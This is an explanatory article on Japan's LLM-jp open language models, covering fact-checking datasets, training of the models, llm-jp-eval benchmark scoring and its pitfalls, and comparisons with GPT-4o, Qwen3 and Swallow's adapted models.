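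For the second task, in *Constructing a Japanese Verdict Prediction Dataset for Fact-Checking of LLM-Generated Texts*, Masano, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) paired each claim with five corpus documents and the user's original question or message. Two people judged each pair, and a third decided when they disagreed.

| | Quiz questions | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 420 | 97 |
| Average claims per answer | 5.6 | 32.1 |
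| Pairs of claim and text | 13,642 | 14,505 |
| Text supports the claim, at least in part | 42.0% | 22.5% |
| Text contradicts the claim | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Text does not settle the matter | 56.2% | 76.6% |
| Agreement between the two judges (κ) | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Cohen's κ measures how often two people agree, corrected for chance. If they agree on a share pₒ of the pairs and would agree on a share pₑ by chance, then κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ). A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these judges often disagreed. One claim was that the Great Fire of Meireki burned down Edo, while the document described only the loss of many residences and part of the castle. Whether the document fully supports the claim depends on how literally one takes "burned down".

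With the best prompt, GPT-4o gave the same label as the human judges for 70% of the quiz pairs. Contradictions, which matter most for catching false statements, were harder. In the first test run, according to Masano and colleagues' Japanese paper on this task, GPT-4o flagged 85 of the 120 pairs that people had marked as contradictions, but also 135 others, so about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. In some of these, GPT-4o treated a claim as contradicted because the document didn't mention it. For example, one claim attributed the novel *Fathers and Sons* to Dostoevsky, and GPT-4o marked it as contradicted because the novel was missing from a document that listed several of his works. The claim is false, since Turgenev wrote the novel, but the document does not show this.

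The Japanese papers report these results but give no download location for the data. LLM-jp has released a different benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, which contains 1,933 claims from eleven models' answers to questions about misinformation on Japanese social media. The *JSFactCheckBench Dataset Terms of Use* permit commercial use but not redistribution. Annotators judged the claims against web pages, so the benchmark tests whether a statement is true but not where a model learned it. Kawahara's laboratory has also built ProcedureFC, which checks instructions by breaking them into steps or flowcharts.

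### Does a matching text explain the answer?

A search can find text that resembles a model's answer, but the model might have given the same answer without that text. The best test would be to retrain the model without the text and see whether the answer changed, but this costs too much for a large model. Masaru Isonuma of NII and Tohoku University uses a cheaper method called unlearning, in which he makes a trained model forget part of its data, such as books or social media posts, and compares its output before and after. If a harmful answer becomes harmless, the forgotten data probably contributed to the harmful answer. The method works well only if the model forgets that data and little else. Researchers also need to know what the model was trained on, so Kawahara's argument applies to unlearning as much as to search.

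The corpus can also support false claims. Kiyomaru and colleagues point out that their system will mark the claim that the earth is flat as supported if the passages it finds agree. Masano and colleagues' version of the Trump example is subtler, because a text about his membership of the Democratic Party in 2005 supports the false claim. Users deciding whether to trust an answer would do better to check it against recent, reliable sources, which they can do just as easily with a closed model. An open corpus is therefore needed to credit authors and trace errors back to training text, but not to help users judge answers.

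Crediting authors is also harder for text that LLM-jp may use only for training, such as LLM-jp-4's news collection. Under Kawahara's rules, a search of these sources can show information about a document but not the document itself. If an answer resembled a news article, users could identify the article through the search but would have to find a copy elsewhere to compare the two.

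## How good are the models, and how is that measured?

LLM-jp has released six generations of models since October 2023.

| Release | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-13B | October 2023 | 13B | about 300B | Apache 2.0 |
| LLM-jp-13B v2.0 | April 2024 | 13B | about 260B | Apache 2.0 |
| LLM-jp-3 | from September 2024 | ten sizes, 150M to 172B | 2.1T for the 172B model | Apache 2.0, but separate terms for the 172B model |
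| LLM-jp-3.1 | May 2025 | 1.8B, 13B, 8×13B | LLM-jp-3 plus further pre-training | Apache 2.0 |
| LLM-jp-4 | April 2026 | 8.6B, 32B | 11.7T | Apache 2.0 |
| LLM-jp-4.1 | September 2026 | 8.6B, 32B, 33B | as for LLM-jp-4 | Apache 2.0 |

NII presented the first model, trained in the troubled 26-day run, as an early result that performed about as well as previous Japanese models. Suzuki's group had practiced on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. For the full model, the group used GPT-2's design, then four years old, because the available software could convert only that design into the format most people use.

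For its second model, LLM-jp switched to the design of Meta's Llama and doubled the length of text the model could handle to 4,096 tokens, according to NII's *Development of the Large Language Model "LLM-jp-13B v2.0"* (2024). It also added safety examples to the fine-tuning. Annotators found violations in 42 of 61 answers from a version without these examples and in 32 from a version with them. When the developers repeated each example 16 times, the count fell to 29, still nearly half of the answers.

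### The 172-billion-parameter model

In October 2023 LLM-jp began working towards a model the size of GPT-3. Early trials on ABCI, a national supercomputer, ran into loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in prediction error that can ruin a training run. GENIAC, an economy ministry programme, paid for the computing used in the main run. NEDO, the funding agency, summarises the work in *オープンかつ日本語に強いGPT-3級大規模言語モデルの構築・事業成果概要* ("Building an open GPT-3-class language model strong in Japanese"). The team planned to train on 1.35 trillion tokens but built a training set of 2.1 trillion. When the funded period ended on 15 August 2024, the model had trained on only about 400 billion.

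LLM-jp moved the run to other machines, released a preview in September after 700 billion tokens, and finished in December. Any group that depends on fixed-term grants of computing time risks delays like this.

The team also found that training depended heavily on ε, a setting in Adam, the standard method for adjusting a model's parameters. At each step, Adam changes a parameter by η × m/(√v + ε), where η sets the overall step size, m is a running average of recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. The gradients indicate how to change the parameter to reduce the error. The constant ε prevents division by zero, but it can make the steps too small when gradients are tiny. If m and √v are both 0.000001, for example, an ε of 0.00000001 gives a step of 0.99η, while an ε of 0.00001 gives only 0.09η. A model trained with the larger ε would learn much more slowly from the same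 text.

NEDO predicted in its summary that the finished model would beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and come close to GPT-4. With 2.1 trillion training tokens, the model had about 12 tokens per parameter, fewer than the roughly 20 that the Chinchilla rule recommends. The 8.6-billion-parameter LLM-jp-4 model has about 1,360 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla rule is meant to give the best model for a given training budget, but a small model trained for much longer costs less to run.

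The LLM-jp-3 series includes the 172-billion-parameter model, seven smaller ordinary models and two mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative sub-networks and use only a few for each token. LLM-jp trained all ten on corpus v3, so researchers can study how behaviour changes with size without changing the source of the text. According to its release list, LLM-jp requires users to get approval for preliminary tuned versions of the largest model, and restricts redistribution and some uses.

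LLM-jp-3.1 followed in May 2025 with extra pre-training and better fine-tuning. NII's *Release of LLM-jp-3.1 Series Instruct4* reports scores on Japanese MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions on which a stronger model marks the answers out of ten. The smallest model's score rose from 4.64 to 6.30, higher than the previous 13-billion-parameter model's 6.21. The largest model, which uses 22 billion of its 73 billion parameters at a time, scored higher than the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

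Part of that gain may come from training on questions like those in the test. The Swallow Project, a Tokyo group that adapts foreign models to Japanese and tests other developers' models, added a note on "in-domain evaluation" to its results for the tuned 3.1 models. An evaluation is in-domain when the training examples resemble the test, so the scores may overstate how well the models handle other requests.

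### How llm-jp-eval works

Miyao's tuning and evaluation group built llm-jp-eval, the project's main tool for testing models on set tasks. *LLM-jp* credits nine developers, including Namgi Han, Takashi Kodama and Bowen Chen. The tool converts existing language datasets into prompts, runs them through a model, and compares each output with a reference answer. It started with nine datasets and had 42 by the time of LLM-jp-4.

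The method of comparison depends on the task. For multiple-choice questions, the output must match the reference exactly. For questions with short written answers, the tool uses character F1, which is 2c/(a + b), where a is the number of characters in the reference, b the number in the output, and c the number they share. One reading question asks for the fastest train time between Tokyo and Shin-Osaka in 2020. The reference, "2 hours 21 minutes", has six characters in Japanese. A model that outputs only those characters scores 1. An equally correct answer that puts them in a polite sentence of 22 characters scores 12/28, or 0.43.

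That question comes from JSQuAD, one of three JGLUE tasks in the tool. The others are JCommonsenseQA, which has five-option questions such as which utensil people use for soup, and JNLI, in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Kawahara, who helped create JGLUE, also contributed to the tool's Japanese arithmetic problems and to JMMLU, his laboratory's Japanese version of a widely used set of four-option exam questions. JTruthfulQA, also from his laboratory, tests whether models repeat superstitions and other false beliefs.

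Some of these datasets were already too easy for specialised models. Kawahara (2024), in *日本語BigBirdの構築* ("Building a Japanese BigBird"), compared people with Waseda's large RoBERTa, which has only 330 million parameters. RoBERTa scored 0.963 on JSQuAD against 0.944 for people, and 0.926 against 0.925 on JNLI. People kept a clear lead only on JCommonsenseQA, with 0.986 against 0.891. He therefore planned harder tests, as well as tests of specialist knowledge and ways to evaluate the text that models write.

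The exam questions had the opposite problem. LLM-jp's first two generations of 13-billion-parameter models scored between 0.24 and 0.32 on them, compared with 0.25 for random guessing. Because almost every model scored close to chance, the test couldn't show which one was better.

### How a high score produced poor answers

To teach the first model to follow instructions, LLM-jp made a dataset named jaster from the training portions of some of the same benchmarks. It left out the test questions, so the model did not train on their answers, but jaster's 136,605 examples did teach the model the format of the tests.

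LLM-jp also ran the models on Japanese Vicuna QA, which has 80 open-ended questions. GPT-4 compared each answer with one from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons that the LLM-jp model won. The table shows four versions with 13 billion parameters.

| Version | jaster? | llm-jp-eval | Multiple choice | Translation | Japanese Vicuna QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
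| v1.0, all parameters tuned | yes | 0.536 | 0.849 | 0.714 | 6.9 |
| v1.0, few parameters tuned | yes | 0.524 | 0.805 | 0.704 | 28.1 |
| v1.1, all parameters tuned | no | 0.365 | 0.221 | 0.759 | 60.0 |
| v2.0, all parameters tuned | no | 0.387 | 0.186 | 0.785 | 65.9 |

The first version has the best llm-jp-eval score, just ahead of the second, but by far the worst result on open questions. *LLM-jp* attributes this to jaster's short, simple answers. A model trained to give a single word or number does well when the reference answer is that short, but it will probably answer a request for travel advice just as briefly. On translation, where outputs are longer, the versions without jaster did slightly better.

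The v1.1 model scored 0.221 on multiple-choice questions, barely above the 0.2 expected from guessing among five options. It may have known more than that score suggests, because exact-match scoring also counts a correct answer as wrong if its format is wrong. Its low average therefore reflects both missing ability and an unsuitable answer style, and llm-jp-eval alone can't separate the two.

When LLM-jp removed jaster, it also added the English originals of its translated instructions and 2,903 new examples written by Japanese annotators, so removing jaster may not account for the whole 53-point gain. The version in the second row was tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. It used the same data as the first version and got almost the same llm-jp-eval score, but did four times as well on open questions, which suggests that the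 tuning method matters too.

With 80 questions, a score of 60 has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points (√(0.6 × 0.4/80)). Chance could easily explain the difference between 60.0 and 65.9, but not the one between 6.9 and 60.0.

LLM-jp stopped fine-tuning on jaster with v1.1 and now reports open-ended tests alongside llm-jp-eval. Those tests avoid the problem of matching strings, but their scores depend on which model judges the answers.

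### LLM-jp-4 against GPT-4o, Qwen3 and GPT-5.4

The two models released in April 2026 are 8B, an ordinary model with 8.6 billion parameters, and 32B-A3B, a mixture of experts with 32 billion. For each token, 32B-A3B uses only 8 of its 128 experts and about 3.8 billion parameters, so it needs much less computation than its size suggests. According to NII's summary of the project, LLM-jp tuned the models on answers to about 1.3 million instructions and on about 150,000 examples of preferred answers. The versions in the table below are "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

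OpenAI's GPT-5.4 marked all the answers. The scores come from LLM-jp's official model card, except those for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which NII reported in its announcement. For models with several reasoning settings, the table shows scores from the medium one.

| Model | MT-Bench, Japanese (of 10) | MT-Bench, English (of 10) | Safety (of 5) | Japanese instructions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 7.54 | 7.79 | 3.69 | 3.54 |
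| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 7.82 | 7.86 | 3.70 | 3.61 |
| GPT-4o | 7.29 | 7.69 | 4.00 | 4.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.14 | 7.69 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.33 | 7.85 | 3.55 | 3.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.87 | 8.89 | 4.43 | 4.82 |

NII's announcement led with both models beating GPT-4o on MT-Bench. GPT-4o is clearly ahead on the other two tests in the table, which are larger, with 336 safety questions and 400 instructions written by people. The models are therefore better than GPT-4o on one well-known test, but not at Japanese in general. The comparison also uses a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. GPT-5.4, which came out a month before LLM-jp-4, is far ahead on every test.

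GPT-5.4 marked its own answers, which could exaggerate its lead because a model may favour text that resembles its own. That bias doesn't explain why LLM-jp-4 beat GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. LLM-jp found GPT-5.4 a stricter judge than GPT-4o, which had marked the LLM-jp-3 models, so the two generations' MT-Bench scores aren't directly comparable.

Longer answers may also have raised LLM-jp-4's MT-Bench scores, because model judges often score them higher. NII acknowledged in *大規模言語モデル「LLM-jp-4.1」シリーズを公開* (2026) ("Release of the LLM-jp-4.1 series") that LLM-jp-4 often included material nobody had asked for. LLM-jp-4.1 gives shorter answers.

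Both LLM-jp-4 models performed about as well in Japanese as Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b on the 42 datasets in llm-jp-eval. A test by an outside company, Third Intelligence, shows the larger model's strengths and weaknesses more clearly. The company ran the test for *llm-jp-4-kappa-32b-a3b-v0.1*, its own further-trained version of LLM-jp-4, using the Swallow Project's software and GPT-4.1 as the judge.

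| Test | LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese MT-Bench | 0.927 | 0.869 | 0.875 |
| Japanese questions that combine several facts | 0.639 | 0.560 | 0.474 |
| University-level exams in Japanese | 0.676 | 0.755 | 0.689 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.490 | 0.712 | 0.636 |
| American mathematics contest | 0.383 | 0.883 | 0.567 |

LLM-jp-4 leads in Japanese conversation and factual questions but is well behind Qwen3 in exams, science and mathematics. Third Intelligence accessed the two foreign models through an online service that may have run compressed versions of them. Compression would lower their scores, so LLM-jp-4's leads may be smaller than they appear, but its deficits are probably real.

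More tuning can close some of the gap. Third Intelligence's extra training, which included reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, raised the contest score to 0.433 and the science score to 0.551. For LLM-jp-4.1, LLM-jp greatly expanded the science and mathematics examples and added the ability to call other programs. NII reports that the new model is better than LLM-jp-4 at mathematics, science and following instructions, and plans to use reinforcement learning for LLM-jp-4.2.

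Some early reports also describe practical use. Kurohashi cites the company GMO Connect, which used the 32B-A3B model to extract structured data from business documents with 93% accuracy. An engineer there first got broken output because of a missed software setting, a common problem with new model formats.

### Would it be better to adapt a foreign model?

A critic of LLM-jp could accept all of these results and still argue that the money would achieve more if spent on continual pre-training of a foreign open-weight model. Such a model already has most of the general ability that LLM-jp pays to build from scratch, so the developers would only need to add Japanese.

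LLM-jp reported early results from six English tests in its own 2024 paper. A 7-billion-parameter model that the company Stability AI had adapted to Japanese averaged 0.530, while the best version of LLM-jp's first 13-billion-parameter model averaged 0.386. LLM-jp concluded that adapting English models works better for English tasks, but these results are weak evidence about performance in Japanese. Adaptation also lowered the English score slightly, from 0.510 for Llama 2 to 0.505 for a Japanese version of it from the company ELYZA.

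The Swallow Project's 2026 models are stronger evidence because the team tested them in Japanese. For *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026), the team trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models on another 200 billion tokens, nearly half of them Japanese web text, then fine-tuned them and applied reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 0.557 on Japanese tasks, the highest of any open model of its size or smaller in February 2026. It scored 4.6 points higher than Alibaba's own finished model on questions about Japan and 3.8 points higher on graduate-level science in Japanese.

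Both models started from the same Qwen3 base, so the difference comes from what each team did afterwards. The Swallow Project also tested its model after each stage. The model's translation and knowledge of Japan improved during continual pre-training and then hardly changed, so those gains seem to come from the added text rather than the later tuning. In English, however, it scored lower on average than Alibaba's version.

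Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Both models have about 8 billion parameters, so pre-training Swallow on 200 billion tokens took around one sixtieth of the compute needed to pre-train LLM-jp-4 on 11.7 trillion. This excludes the compute Alibaba used to train Qwen3, which a Japanese team building on that model doesn't have to repeat.

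The method also works on larger models. ABCI's *最先端AIモデルの研究開発* ("Research and development of cutting-edge AI models") describes how the same group trained OpenAI's gpt-oss models on 400 billion more tokens. The group's 120-billion-parameter version scored highest in both Japanese and English among open models up to that size. LLM-jp has published nothing comparable at that scale since LLM-jp-3, although it plans to release a 332-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model by March 2027.

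Naoaki Okazaki and Rio Yokota of the Institute of Science Tokyo lead the Swallow Project and also work in LLM-jp, where Okazaki heads the group for models that handle images. Swallow publishes its methods and much of its data, and uses the Apache 2.0 licence for the models it built on Alibaba's Qwen3. It can't publish the text that Alibaba used for the original training.

In slides for an education ministry working group in April 2026, Kurohashi repeated the scientific argument for openness and applied it to open-weight models. He added that the supply of these models might not last, because Llama had lost momentum, leading members of the Qwen team had left in March, and nobody could be sure that Alibaba would keep releasing open models. He also argued that LLM-jp's models had already reached about the same level as Qwen3.

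The point about science is sound, but it doesn't show that training from scratch gives better Japanese. The supply argument applies to future models, since a team that has already downloaded Qwen3 can keep using it. If new releases stopped, adapted models would gradually fall behind, and a group that had never trained its own model might need years to learn how. That is a reason to maintain the skill, though perhaps not to train every new model from scratch.

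The claim that LLM-jp-4 matched Qwen3 fits the averages on llm-jp-eval, but not Third Intelligence's results in science and mathematics. The results of an image-reading version support the claim better. That version matched Qwen3-VL 8B on average across Japanese tasks and did particularly well on Japanese culture and common knowledge, with about a tenth as many tokens in its image training. But it was compared with Alibaba's original model, and opponents of training from scratch would want a comparison with a version adapted to Japanese.

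NII expects to use both kinds of model. In the same slides, Kurohashi proposed an AI service for about 1.43 million researchers, graduate students and final-year undergraduates. He used LLM-jp-4 8B to estimate how many processors the service would need, but the plan is to run several leading open models.
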